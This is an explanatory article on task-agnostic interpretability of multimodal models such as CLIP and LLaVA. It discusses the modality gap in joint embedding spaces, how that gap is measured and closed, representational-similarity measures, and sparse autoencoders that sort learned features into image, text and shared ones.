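# Task-agnostic interpretability of multimodal models: how they link and separate images, text and other inputs

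## What makes an interpretability method task-agnostic, and what does it look for in a multimodal model?

A multimodal model is a neural network that takes in more than one kind of input, or modality, such as images and text. The network turns every input into vectors (long lists of numbers), and interpretability is the study of what those vectors stand for and what the network does with them.

To be useful, a multimodal model has to connect inputs that have nothing in common as raw data, a problem that text-only models don't have. A photograph of a red bus is a grid of pixel values, while the words "a red bus" are a string of characters. The model may also have to represent things that only one input contains, such as the reflections on the road in the photograph.

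Researchers often study a multimodal model through a task, by asking it a question and tracing how it produced the answer. Task-agnostic methods look for structure directly in the model's vectors, without asking a question.

### Two kinds of model

*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) covers three main families of models: text-to-image models, dual encoders and generative vision-language models. The last two take images as input.

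A dual encoder consists of two separate networks, one per modality. The best-known example is CLIP, which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). For a photograph with the caption "a red bus on a wet street", the image encoder produces one vector for the whole picture. In many versions this encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. The text encoder splits the caption into word fragments called tokens and adds a marker at the end. The top-layer vector at that marker represents the whole caption. CLIP then multiplies each vector by a separate learned matrix, so that both have the same number of entries, and rescales both to length one. The photograph and caption are now points in a joint embedding space, where the model can compare them.

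The training data, 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, contain no list of what is in each picture. All the model has to go on is which text belongs to which image. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training minimises the following loss:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(L_I + L_T)$$

$$L_I = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(z^I_i\cdot z^T_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(z^I_i\cdot z^T_j/\tau)}$$

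$$L_T = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(z^I_i\cdot z^T_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(z^I_j\cdot z^T_i/\tau)}$$

Here $z^I_i$ is the vector of image $i$ and $z^T_j$ is the vector of text $j$. Both have length one, so their product $z^I_i\cdot z^T_j$ is the cosine of the angle between them, a similarity between −1 and 1. The fraction in $L_I$ is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image $i$ out of all $N$ captions. $L_T$ uses the probability of the right image for a given caption out of all $N$ images. CLIP used an $N$ of 32,768, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong captions.

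The remaining symbol, $\tau$, is the temperature, which the model learns along with its other parameters. It sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. Suppose the right caption has a similarity of 0.30 to the photograph and a wrong one has 0.25. At CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07, the right caption gets about twice the weight of the wrong one. At 0.01, the lowest value allowed in training, it gets almost 150 times the weight.

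Adding the same amount to every similarity in the batch does not change this loss, because the resulting factor cancels between the numerator and denominator of each fraction. A matching image and text therefore need to be closer to each other than mismatched ones are, but they don't need to be close in absolute terms. This allows a modality gap, in which images and texts occupy different regions of the joint space.

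A generative vision-language model works differently because it outputs text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which researchers now often study. The photograph of the bus again goes through a CLIP image encoder, but LLaVA keeps a separate vector for each patch instead of one vector for the whole image. A learned matrix converts each patch vector to the size of a word vector in Vicuna, a language model. Vicuna then processes the converted patches and the words of the user's request together in one sequence. Each position in the sequence has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for each possible next token.

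In the first stage of LLaVA's training, the model learns to produce a photograph's caption when asked for a brief description of the photograph. Training raises the probability of each token in the caption, given the image, the request and the preceding tokens. No term in this objective compares an image vector with a text vector. This stage uses 595,000 image-caption pairs and changes only the connecting matrix. The second stage also changes the language model. The image encoder stays frozen in both stages.

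The language model has therefore learned words long before its training on images begins. More recent models are trained in the same order. *Gaze Heads* (2026) describes modern vision-language models as language models that developers fine-tune to take in image tokens. This raises the question of whether the model represents images with the features it already had for words or develops new ones.

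### Working without a question

A method is task-agnostic if it finds structure in a model without task labels, a task loss or a chosen target answer. A task label is a description that a person attaches to an input, such as "bus" for a picture. A task loss measures how badly the model does at some job, such as naming the object in a picture. A target answer is an output, such as the word "red", whose probability the researcher wants to explain.

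In *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations* (February 2025), Yan, Cui and colleagues used the phrase "task-agnostic interpretability tools" for methods that sort CLIP's features by modality. The CLIP paper had already used "task-agnostic" to describe models that can do many tasks without further training. The survey by Lin and colleagues draws a similar distinction between supervised methods, which need a labelled dataset, and unsupervised ones. That distinction is looser because a method can work without labels and still target a particular answer, as when a researcher gives the model an unlabelled photograph and traces its answer back through the network.

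Two studies of closely related models show the difference. Both models combine a CLIP image encoder with Vicuna.

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs*, started from a question. They took 1,000 photographs of animals and asked LLaVA for the animal's colour, much as one might ask "what colour is the bus?" They wanted to know which parts of the network produce the answer, and looked mainly at attention heads, the components that copy information from one position in the sequence to another. Each of the 1,024 heads received a score:

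$$S = \log p(b \mid h + o) - \log p(b \mid h)$$

In this formula, $b$ is the answer token (for instance "brown"), $h$ is the running vector at the last position before the head's layer, and $o$ is what the head adds to it. A high $S$ means the head's contribution makes "brown" more likely. Computing the same score for each image patch gives a heat map over the photograph. Yu and Ananiadou inspected 200 cases by eye and found that the highest-scoring patches were those showing the animal.

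They also replaced the photograph with a sentence such as "Dog is brown" and repeated the measurement. Eight of the ten most important heads stayed the same. One head in layer 19 was far more important with images, with a share of 19.4% compared with 6.2% for text.

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) looked for features in LLaVA-NeXT, a successor of LLaVA, without trying to explain a particular answer. They ran 1.2 million captioned images through the model and collected running vectors from random image and text positions. They then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on these vectors. SAEs are small networks that rebuild a vector from a few features in a large dictionary. Each dictionary held about 32,000 features, of which five on average were active at once. People then looked at what activated a feature in images and, separately, in text, and judged whether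 the two descriptions matched. Matches were more common in deeper layers, but the raters saw only 25 features from each of five layers, which is a small sample for judging a trend.

Now suppose the bus has an advertisement on its side. Yu and Ananiadou's score would give the advertisement little weight, because it doesn't help produce the word "red". A dictionary may well contain a feature for printed lettering, and that feature will be active whether or not anyone asks about the lettering. The heads that matter for one question also may not matter for another. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) identifies 32 heads that fetch text from the right region of an image, but finds a partly different set when the target is a shape or a drawn object.

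However, tracing an answer can show that a component affects it. In the model Qwen3-VL-8B, *Gaze Heads* identifies 100 of 1,152 attention heads that follow the image region the model is describing. Redirecting these heads to another region moved the model's answer to that region 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. Tracing can also overturn a reasonable guess. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) found that the image tokens with the strongest effect on an answer often lie outside the object in question, which fits poorly with Yu and Ananiadou's tidy heat maps.

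A dictionary of features gives no such evidence by itself. *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* gives the example of an SAE feature that responds to pies. The feature may have nothing to do with how the model recognises a pie, and testing this requires switching it off and checking the output. Rajaram and colleagues' experiments have the same problem on a larger scale. When they set all image positions to zero after layer 12, the model's descriptions stayed about as coherent as before. Three of their five dictionaries come from later layers (16, 20 and 24), so the image features in those dictionaries may be real but have little effect on what the model writes.

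### How agnostic is task-agnostic?

"Task-agnostic" describes what goes into the search for structure, but the results can still depend on the researcher's choices.

Someone has to choose the data an SAE is trained on, and the SAE can only learn features for things that occur in that data. Rajaram and colleagues replaced LLaVA-NeXT's vectors with an SAE's reconstructions and tested the model on standard sets of questions about images. Accuracy fell slightly when they replaced only the vectors at image positions. When they replaced the vectors at all positions, accuracy fell to near chance and the answers stopped making sense. They think this was probably because the SAE had learned from captions and simple instructions, while the tests used more complex multiple-choice questions.

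Many of the methods also need paired data, meaning inputs from two modalities with the same content. Yan and colleagues, for example, measure whether a feature belongs to images or to text by comparing its activation on an image with its activation on the matching caption. Pairings are not task labels, but they still come from outside the model and can be wrong. For example, a web caption for a photo of a bus may name the bus company without mentioning the bus. *TIB* (2026) lists clean image–text alignment among the strong assumptions on which many existing methods for vision-language models depend.

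Researchers tend to use tasks to check their results, as in the question-answering tests above. Lin and colleagues' survey lists image retrieval (finding the right image for a text) and segmentation among the tasks in studies that describe CLIP's internal components in words. A method without any external check would be hard to trust, but good retrieval shows only that a decomposition has kept the information that retrieval needs, which may be a small part of what the model represents.

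### Concepts as directions

Underneath much of this work lies the linear representation hypothesis: a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's vector space, and the further a vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. If this is right, a vector $x$ breaks down into a sum:

$$x \approx b + \sum_k a_k d_k$$

Here $b$ is a constant offset, $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$, and $a_k$ is its activation, which is zero for nearly all features on any given input. The photograph of the bus might activate the features "bus", "red" and "wet surface", each by some amount.

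Rajaram and colleagues tested the idea on LLaVA-NeXT. A linear classifier could identify a picture's category in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, from the average vector of the picture's patches, about as well as classifiers built on dedicated image models. They also took the average vector for one category, subtracted the average for another, and added the difference to the image positions. When they pushed the model towards "pizza" in this way, it responded to a photograph of hay bales on a farm by describing a picnic. So the directions exist and, at least for these categories, moving along them changes the output. Both tests used category labels, so part of the evidence for the hypothesis behind task-agnostic methods comes from methods that depend on a chosen task. The hypothesis also has known exceptions. Rajaram and colleagues cite the days of the week, which language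 models appear to encode nonlinearly.

These directions often don't match single neurons, meaning single entries in the vector, so concepts can't always be read off one number at a time. The mismatch arises because many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they activate for inputs with several unrelated meanings. According to the same essay, Goh and colleagues (2021) found a "politics neuron" in CLIP that encodes both Donald Trump and LGBTQ values, depending on how active it is.

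A common explanation is superposition. *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) notes that the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP outputs vectors with 512 entries. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but there are more than 512 concepts worth representing. Many more directions fit if they can be slightly off a right angle, but they then interfere with each other, so a strong signal for "bus" also produces a faint one for "violin". The model can tolerate this interference as long as few concepts occur together. But each entry then contributes to many directions, so a single neuron may respond to both buses and violins.

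A second reason applies to the final vectors of a dual encoder. Rotating all image and text vectors in the same way leaves every similarity, and therefore the loss, unchanged, so the objective doesn't favour directions that line up with individual entries.

It is less clear how bad the problem is in practice. Raters in *Line of Sight* found SAE features only slightly easier to interpret than neurons, and both scored well. *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities* questions whether superposition is the right account, and suggests that some studies may confuse it with neurons whose meaning depends on how strongly they fire. This mistake is easy to make when researchers look only at the images that activate a neuron most.

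### Shared and separate

Once researchers have features or some other description of the vectors, they look for what the modalities share and what is specific to each. The shared part is what the model represents in the same or matching ways for the photograph of the bus and for its caption. As for what is specific to each, a texture may be easy to see but nearly impossible to describe, and a word like "never" has no obvious picture. The split researchers find depends partly on their method. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) reports mostly shared features in a model that was sparse from the start, whereas SAEs added to a finished CLIP had given mostly single-modality ones.

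Researchers use four families of methods to study these questions. Geometric methods measure where images and texts lie in a joint embedding space and how the two groups are arranged. Sparse autoencoders break the vectors into features, which researchers can sort by the modality that activates them. A third family describes image representations in words, usually by finding the text vectors that best account for them. Measures of interaction separate what the image and the text each contribute on their own from what arises only when the model has both. One of these measures, EMAP, keeps only the part of the output that is a sum of an image contribution and a text contribution.

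## What does the layout of a joint embedding space show?

A dual encoder places images and texts in one space, but the two can form separate groups there. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to report this separation, called the modality gap. In CLIP the two groups were completely separate, and models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences also had a gap. CLIP's average image vector and average text vector were 0.82 apart, and the maximum possible distance between two vectors in that space is 2. A photograph of a red bus can therefore be closer to a photograph of a kitchen than to its own caption.

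This looks like a failure of training, but it needn't do any harm. Suppose every image vector has the form $(c, +g)$ and every text vector the form $(c', -g)$, where $c$ and $c'$ hold the content and $g$ is a fixed number that marks the modality. The similarity of an image and a text is then:

$$(c,+g)\cdot(c',-g)=c\cdot c'-g^2$$

The gap lowers every image-text score by the same $g^2$, so it doesn't change the ranking. If the content parts have the same average in both modalities, the image and text means are $2g$ apart. CLIP's means are 0.82 apart, so under that assumption $g$ is 0.41 and $g^2$ is about 0.17. Without the gap, a correct caption that scores 0.30 and a wrong one that scores 0.25 would score 0.47 and 0.42.

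Even in this simple example, the gap brings the scores of right and wrong captions closer together, because each vector has length one and a larger $g$ leaves less length for the content. Deleting the last entry and rescaling the vectors to length one raises the scores from 0.30 and 0.25 to 0.56 and 0.50. The right caption still scores higher, and by slightly more than before, as it would at a slightly lower temperature.

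### Why images and texts separate

Liang and colleagues traced part of the gap to the state of the model before training. They took 5,000 vectors from each of three trained networks and found average cosine similarities of between 0.47 and 0.56 within each network. Vectors that pointed equally in all directions would average zero, so each network's vectors occupy only a narrow cone of its space. The cone doesn't depend on training. In an image network with random weights the average was 0.99, and the cone appeared even when the input was random noise. Each new set of random weights produces a different cone, so the two encoders of a model like CLIP start out in different cones.

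Two CLIP models were trained on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions, to test how much the starting position affects the gap between image and text vectors. One model started with a gap of 1.19 and ended with a gap of 1.30. The other model's text vectors were rotated onto its image vectors before training, which cut the starting gap to 0.04, and it ended with a gap of 0.75. The starting position therefore affects the size of the gap, but a model that starts with almost no gap still develops one.

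The contrastive loss may also help keep image and text vectors apart. Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text vectors towards each other by varying amounts and recomputed the loss. At a temperature of 0.01, the value CLIP reaches in training, the loss was lowest at the original distance. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss. They reproduced this pattern with six artificial image-text pairs on a sphere, but only when two of the images were closer to each other's text than to their own.

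Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, explain why such mistakes and a low temperature together favour a gap. Let $a_{ij}$ be the similarity between image $i$ and text $j$. At a very low temperature, the loss for image $i$ is approximately:

$$L_i \approx \frac{\max_j a_{ij}-a_{ii}}{\tau}$$

This is zero if the right caption has the highest similarity. Suppose the right caption has 0.25 and a wrong one has 0.30. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss is about 5. The model can lower it by learning to rank the captions correctly. If it can't do that, it can squeeze all the similarities towards their average. Halving the differences cuts the loss to about 2.5, even though the wrong caption still ranks first. Seen from the image, the captions then form a tight cluster some distance away.

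Their July 2026 experiment used only images. They gave two image encoders the same starting weights and showed each a different random alteration of the same handwritten digit, with rotation, cropping and noise. The two groups of vectors ended up 0.75 apart at a temperature of 0.01, but only about 0.07 apart at 0.09 and above. Neither starting positions nor differences between pictures and language can explain this gap.

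*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) argues that the main cause is an information imbalance in the data. A caption like "a red bus on a wet street" leaves out most of what is in the photograph. The image encoder can't predict which details a caption will mention, so it can't match the caption's vector exactly. Once matching pairs are as close as they can get, the model can lower the loss further only by pushing mismatched pairs apart. CLIP's loss compares images only with texts, so this separates the modalities.

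One test of the idea used artificial images of digits with five further attributes, such as colour and thickness. The images stayed the same while the captions named between one and five of the attributes, and the gap shrank as the captions named more. In CLIP models trained on web images, cutting the captions to a half or a quarter of their length widened the gap.

*It's Not a Modality Gap* (Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe, 2024) offers an alternative to the data account. It reports a gap even in an idealised setting and proposes calling it a "contrastive gap". Schrodi and colleagues repeated the experiment with two identical image encoders that received identical images, and found a gap of only 0.058. The gap grew to 0.265 when they randomly cropped one of the two images half of the time.

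An information imbalance doesn't easily explain Mager and colleagues' results on digits, because both encoders received equally altered images. The results fit together better if the gap depends on whether the model can predict one half of a pair from the other. It can when the images are identical, and almost no gap appears. When the images are cropped or rotated, it can't do so perfectly, and at a low temperature, separating the two encoders' outputs then lowers the loss. No caption fully determines its photograph, so we should expect a gap in CLIP however its encoders are initialised.

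That interpretation rests mostly on small experiments. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) similarly criticizes most earlier work for testing its explanations on a small number of pairs.

### Three ways to measure the gap

The most common measure is the distance between the modality means:

$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\right\rVert$$

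Here $x_i$ is an image vector and $y_i$ the vector of its text. The measure reduces each modality to a single point, so it doesn't capture any difference in shape. It also doesn't depend on which text belongs to which image, so shuffling the captions wouldn't change it. Schrodi and colleagues add that the same distance can mean different things in different models. For example, 0.8 is a lot if the images lie in a narrow cone, but less if they spread over the whole sphere. Their alternative, the relative modality gap, divides the average distance between matching pairs by the sum of that distance and the average distance within the modalities.

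Linear separability is the accuracy of a linear classifier at distinguishing image vectors from text vectors. An accuracy of 50% is chance level, and 100% means that a flat boundary separates the modalities completely. The classifier can detect a gap even when the modalities' means are close together. Mager and colleagues also trained their digit encoders with a modified loss, xNCE, at a temperature of 0.01. The means were only 0.09 apart, but the classifier still classified nearly every vector correctly.

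However, accuracy is a poor guide to the size of a gap, because once the groups are fully separated it stays at 100% however much farther apart they move. It is also a poor guide to how many of the vectors' entries differ between the groups. Schrodi and colleagues found that two entries of CLIP's vectors are enough to separate images from texts perfectly, while most of the other entries have similar averages in both modalities. Like the distance between means, linear separability does not depend on which image is paired with which text.

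*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) borrows a third measure from out-of-distribution detection, which tries to recognise inputs unlike a model's training data. The measure uses the distance from a vector to its tenth-nearest neighbour. If texts are much further from their nearest images than images are from each other, the two groups don't mix.

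Nearest-neighbour distances can reveal differences that the other two measures miss. Suppose the images lie on the surface of a hollow shell and the texts lie inside it. The two means could coincide and no flat boundary could separate the groups, but every text would still be far from the nearest image. Such shells are realistic, since earlier work cited by Dhimoïla and colleagues found CLIP-like vectors near the surface of hollow ellipsoids. However, nearest-neighbour distances don't measure whether neighbours match in content. The ten images nearest to the bus caption could all show kitchens, and the distances would not reveal the mismatch.

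### Closing the gap

In the example with $(c,+g)$ and $(c',-g)$, one can delete the last entry without affecting retrieval. Real models break the assumptions behind this.

One assumption is that $g$ is the same for every input in a modality, but Schrodi and colleagues found that the entries that separate the modalities vary a lot within one modality and hardly at all in the other. Suppose each image has its own value $g_i$, while all texts share $-g$. The score becomes $c\cdot c'-g_i g$. Deleting the entry doesn't change how captions rank for a given image, because $g_i g$ is the same for every caption. But it can change which image ranks first for a given caption, because $g_i g$ differs between images.

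The example also assumes that the gap has nothing to do with content. Liang and colleagues shifted the means together by moving each image to $x-\lambda\Delta$ and each text to $y+\lambda\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the means and $\lambda$ sets the size of the shift. Before rescaling, the new score is:

$$x\cdot y+\lambda(x\cdot\Delta-y\cdot\Delta)-\lambda^2\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

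The last term is constant, but the middle term is constant only if all images extend equally far along $\Delta$, and all texts do too. If captions about vehicles extend further in that direction than captions about food, the shift changes the two groups' scores by different amounts.

Rescaling the vectors to length one can do further damage, because the shift leaves some shorter than others. In an example from Schrodi and colleagues with four-entry vectors, the image has a cosine similarity of 0.995 to the right text and 0.975 to a wrong one. Deleting the first entry, which is by far the largest, changes these similarities to 0.822 and 0.917, so the wrong text becomes the closer match.

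In trained models, moving the means together has helped little. Liang and colleagues tried it on zero-shot classification, where the model picks the class name whose vector is closest to the picture's vector. On the satellite images of EuroSAT, narrowing the gap raised accuracy from 54.1% to 56.5%. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, widening the gap worked better, raising accuracy from 90.1% to 90.8%. They chose the best size of shift for each dataset, so gains this small are weak evidence that either change helps.

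Schrodi and colleagues compared CLIP's directions for objects and attributes in text with those in images. Correcting for the gap between image and text embeddings raised the average similarity between corresponding directions from 0.39 to 0.86, but accuracy at naming objects barely changed (46.87% to 46.84%).

According to Dhimoïla and colleagues, most earlier attempts to close the gap between image and text embeddings, by shifting the means or deleting the entries that separate the two, made models worse at connecting images and text. In their own comparison, removing features that respond to only one modality closed the gap. A baseline that only corrected the means had better retrieval recall but left the gap open.

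Researchers can also shrink the gap during training, so that the rest of the space can adapt. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on MS COCO with several losses. Their own loss, xNCE, swaps a share of the image and text vectors in each batch, so that some of the wrong candidates come from the same modality as the query. If the modalities drift apart, these wrong candidates are closer to the query than the right match is, and the loss rises. The regularised loss in the table, from Fahim and colleagues, adds terms that pull pairs together and spread vectors out. Recall@1 is the share of images for which the right caption ranks first.

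| Training | Distance between means | Linear separability | Recall@1 | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, temperature starting at 0.01 | 0.88 | 99.98% | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Standard loss, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 50.1% | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| Regularised loss | 0.12 | 80.4% | 76.3% | 43.6% |
| xNCE, 1% swapped | 0.12 | 74.3% | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| xNCE, 50% swapped | 0.05 | 54.0% | 75.2% | 46.3% |

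Recall@1 is nearly the same at a distance of 0.88 as at 0.05, as expected from the simple example. Raising the temperature also closes the gap but lowers recall by 26 percentage points. Since xNCE closes most of the gap without this loss, the high temperature itself, rather than the smaller gap, probably causes it. Zero-shot accuracy varies more, but doesn't follow the size of the gap either.

Comparing existing models is equally inconclusive. Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 models and found that those with a larger gap performed slightly better, probably because of other differences such as model size. When they compared only models trained on the same data, a larger gap went with worse performance in most cases, but few of these results were statistically significant. The size of the gap is therefore a poor way to judge how well a model connects images and text.

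### Comparing structure instead of position

Two groups of vectors can lie far apart and still have the same internal arrangement. Measures of representational similarity compare these arrangements. They require paired data but no joint space, so they also work for an image model and a language model that were trained separately.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts with $N$ pairs. The image vectors form the rows of a matrix $X$ and the text vectors the rows of a matrix $Y$, each with its average row subtracted. The table $K=XX^\top$ then contains the similarity of every image to every other image, and $L=YY^\top$ does the same for the texts. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

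$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

The CKA score is 1 if the tables are proportional to each other. Rotating or rescaling one set of vectors doesn't change the score, and subtracting the averages removes the distance between the means. CKA can therefore be high in a model with a large modality gap.

The score can also be high when the models have nothing in common. Random vectors with many entries are almost at right angles to each other, so if there are far more entries than inputs, each image resembles only itself and so does each text, which makes the two tables look alike. A model whose vectors have more entries may score higher for this reason alone. Shuffling the pairs and seeing how far the score falls is a sensible check.

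Mutual nearest neighbours is a more local measure. For each pair $i$, one finds the $k$ images nearest to the image and the $k$ texts nearest to the text. If $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the sets of pairs to which these neighbours belong, the score is the average overlap:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|A_i\cap B_i|}{k}$$

If the two photographs nearest to the bus photograph show a tram and a lorry, the overlap for $k=2$ is complete when the two captions nearest to the bus caption belong to those same photographs. With 1,000 pairs and $k=10$, two unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance. The measure does not reflect anything beyond the nearest neighbours, such as whether both models place buses closer to bicycles than to kitchens.

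The platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that separately trained models, including vision models and language models, converge on one structure. The reasoning is that images and words both reflect the same world, so models that get better at either should represent that world in similar ways.

CLIP can't confirm the hypothesis, because its encoders are trained together with a loss that rewards agreement, but it can show how far they agree under these favourable conditions. Schrodi and colleagues computed an average image vector and an average text vector for each class in several image collections. For every class, they ranked the other classes by closeness, once using the image vectors and once using the text vectors. Their score was the number of swaps of adjacent classes needed to turn one ranking into the other, divided by the largest possible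 number. Lower scores mean closer agreement, and two unrelated rankings would score about 0.5. In collections with 100 classes, CLIP and a similar model called SigLIP always scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Only CLIP on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, did clearly better, at 0.34.

Taken at face value, this result means that images and texts agree on these rankings no better than chance, even in models built to match them. But every swap counts equally, and most swaps in a list of 100 classes involve distant classes, whose order may be close to arbitrary. Comparing mutual nearest neighbours could still reveal agreement among the closest classes. The result is therefore evidence that images and texts don't share the same structure throughout, but they may still share local neighbourhoods. It also helps explain why shifting the means doesn't improve performance, since a shift can't reorder the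 neighbours within a modality.

### Dividing the space into shared and private parts

Some methods try to separate what the modalities have in common from what only one of them contains. They treat each vector as a sum of two components:

$$x=s_x+p_x,\qquad y=s_y+p_y$$

The components $s_x$ and $s_y$ lie in a shared subspace, a set of directions that both modalities use. The components $p_x$ and $p_y$ lie in private subspaces, one for each modality. For example, the reflections in the bus photograph belong in $p_x$.

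Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Verse*, built this division into LatentVerse, an analysis tool aimed mainly at biomedical research. Users upload the vectors their models produced for each modality, and a lightweight fine-tuning method called MultiLoReFT separates the shared part from the private ones. In their experiments, each part had a rank of four, meaning at most four independent directions. The tool runs the same tests on every part, including measures of how clearly the vectors cluster, how well they withstand added noise, and how well simple classifiers can predict a label from them.

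The first test used artificial data made from six hidden factors, two shared by both modalities and two private to each. Information about labels based on the shared factors was mainly in the shared part of the representation, and labels based on private factors were easiest to recover from the private part for the corresponding modality. This is an easy test because the data was built from separate shared and private factors.

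They then analyzed electrocardiograms and heart MRI scans from UK Biobank, a large health study. Biological sex separated most clearly in the shared part, which makes sense because sex affects both the heart's electrical activity and its shape. They compared the undivided vectors on two other characteristics. The PQ interval, a delay in the heart's electrical signal, was much easier to predict from the electrocardiograms, and pulmonary hypertension seemed easier to predict from the MRI scans. The vectors that predicted a characteristic less well may still encode it in a way that simple classifiers can't use.

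The division also depends on the chosen rank. A shared part with four directions may be too small to hold everything that two modalities have in common, and the rest could end up in the private parts. Three researchers tried the tool, and one said its reports "take some trust that the tool correctly generated the answers". They couldn't trace a finding back to individual samples, but a later version makes this possible.

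LatentVerse found sex in the shared part because the researchers had a label for sex and looked for it. The division alone doesn't show which concepts are shared, and neither do the other geometric measures. The gap, CKA and nearest neighbours, like CLIP's loss, stay the same when all the vectors are rotated together, so none of these measures can identify a direction for "bus". A mutual-neighbour score of 0.3 could mean close agreement on vehicles and none on food, or weak agreement on everything.

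Knowing where a concept lies may not settle whether images and text share it. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors each contain features for baseball. These features tend to be active for the same image-text pairs but point in different directions.

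## How can learned features be sorted into image, text and shared ones?

Researchers can test whether images and texts share a concept, such as "bus", by breaking the model's vectors into features and measuring how strongly each modality activates each feature. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) describes two main ways to get features with one meaning each: modifying a trained model's vectors, for example with an SAE, or changing how the model is trained.

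### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes in one vector, such as CLIP's vector for the bus photograph, and tries to rebuild it from a few features. It starts with an encoder, which computes a score for every feature in the dictionary:

$$u = W(x-b)$$

Here $x$ is the vector, $b$ is a learned offset and $W$ is a learned matrix with one row per feature. With a dictionary of only five features, the photograph might score 0.9 for "bus", 0.6 for "red", 0.4 for "wet surface", 0.1 for "violin" and −0.3 for "kitchen".

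The next step, top-K selection, keeps the $K$ highest scores and sets the others, along with any negative scores, to zero. With $K=3$, the photograph's sparse code is (0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0). This removes the small score for "violin", which may just be interference between overlapping directions.

A decoder then turns the code back into a vector:

$$\hat{x} = b+\sum_k a_k d_k$$

This is the sum from the linear representation hypothesis, where $a_k$ is the activation of feature $k$ and $d_k$ is its direction. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and the directions to minimize the reconstruction loss $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ over many vectors. Since each reconstruction uses only $K$ features, directions that are useful for many inputs lower the loss most. The training data contain no names for the features, so researchers name them afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate them most.

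A larger $K$ makes the reconstruction more accurate, but a code with many active features is harder to interpret. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on this trade-off, using 600,000 vectors from each of four vision-language models. They chose BatchTopK, which selects the highest scores across a whole batch of vectors. For 100 vectors and $K=32$, it keeps the 3,200 highest scores wherever they occur, so a crowded street scene can use more features than a photograph of a blank wall.

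Some features never reach the top $K$ for any input. These are called dead features, and researchers usually leave them out of the analysis.

### One dictionary for both modalities

Researchers can compare modalities by training a single SAE on both image and text vectors. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) did this with CLIP. It is a revised version of *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, and the two versions differ in ways that matter for the results.

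For an image vector $x$ and the vector $y$ of its caption, the loss is:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert^2$$

The two loss terms use the same dictionary, but neither compares the photograph's code with the caption's, so shuffling the captions among the photographs would not change the total loss. If the photograph and its caption both activate a "bus" feature, they do so because the feature helps to rebuild each of them separately.

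The modality gap may even lead an SAE to learn separate image and text features for the same concept. In the simplified example, now with identical content, the photograph has the vector $(c,+g)$ and its caption has $(c,-g)$. A shared feature in the direction $(c,0)$ rebuilds the content but misses the last entry. The offset $b$ can't fix this because it is the same for both modalities, so the SAE would need a second active feature for the gap. With separate features for $(c,+g)$ and $(c,-g)$, it can rebuild either vector using one. A strict limit on active features could therefore make the SAE split a concept in two even when the model represents its content identically in both modalities.

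How an SAE selects its features seems to affect whether they respond to one modality or both. In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), standard SAEs mostly learned features for one modality, whereas an SAE based on matching pursuit found more that responded to both. Matching pursuit chooses features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. A simplified explanation is that once a first feature has accounted for the gap between images and text, what remains of a photograph and its caption can look more alike.

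How many image and text features an SAE finds also depends partly on its training data. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on seven mixtures of image and text vectors. The dominant modality in each mixture strongly influenced how many features of each kind the SAE found, although the most heavily used features stayed much the same.

One modality can be more useful than another as training data. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares SAEs trained only on images with SAEs trained only on captions. Each did best on its own modality, but the caption-trained SAEs transferred better to the other modality and had no dead features.

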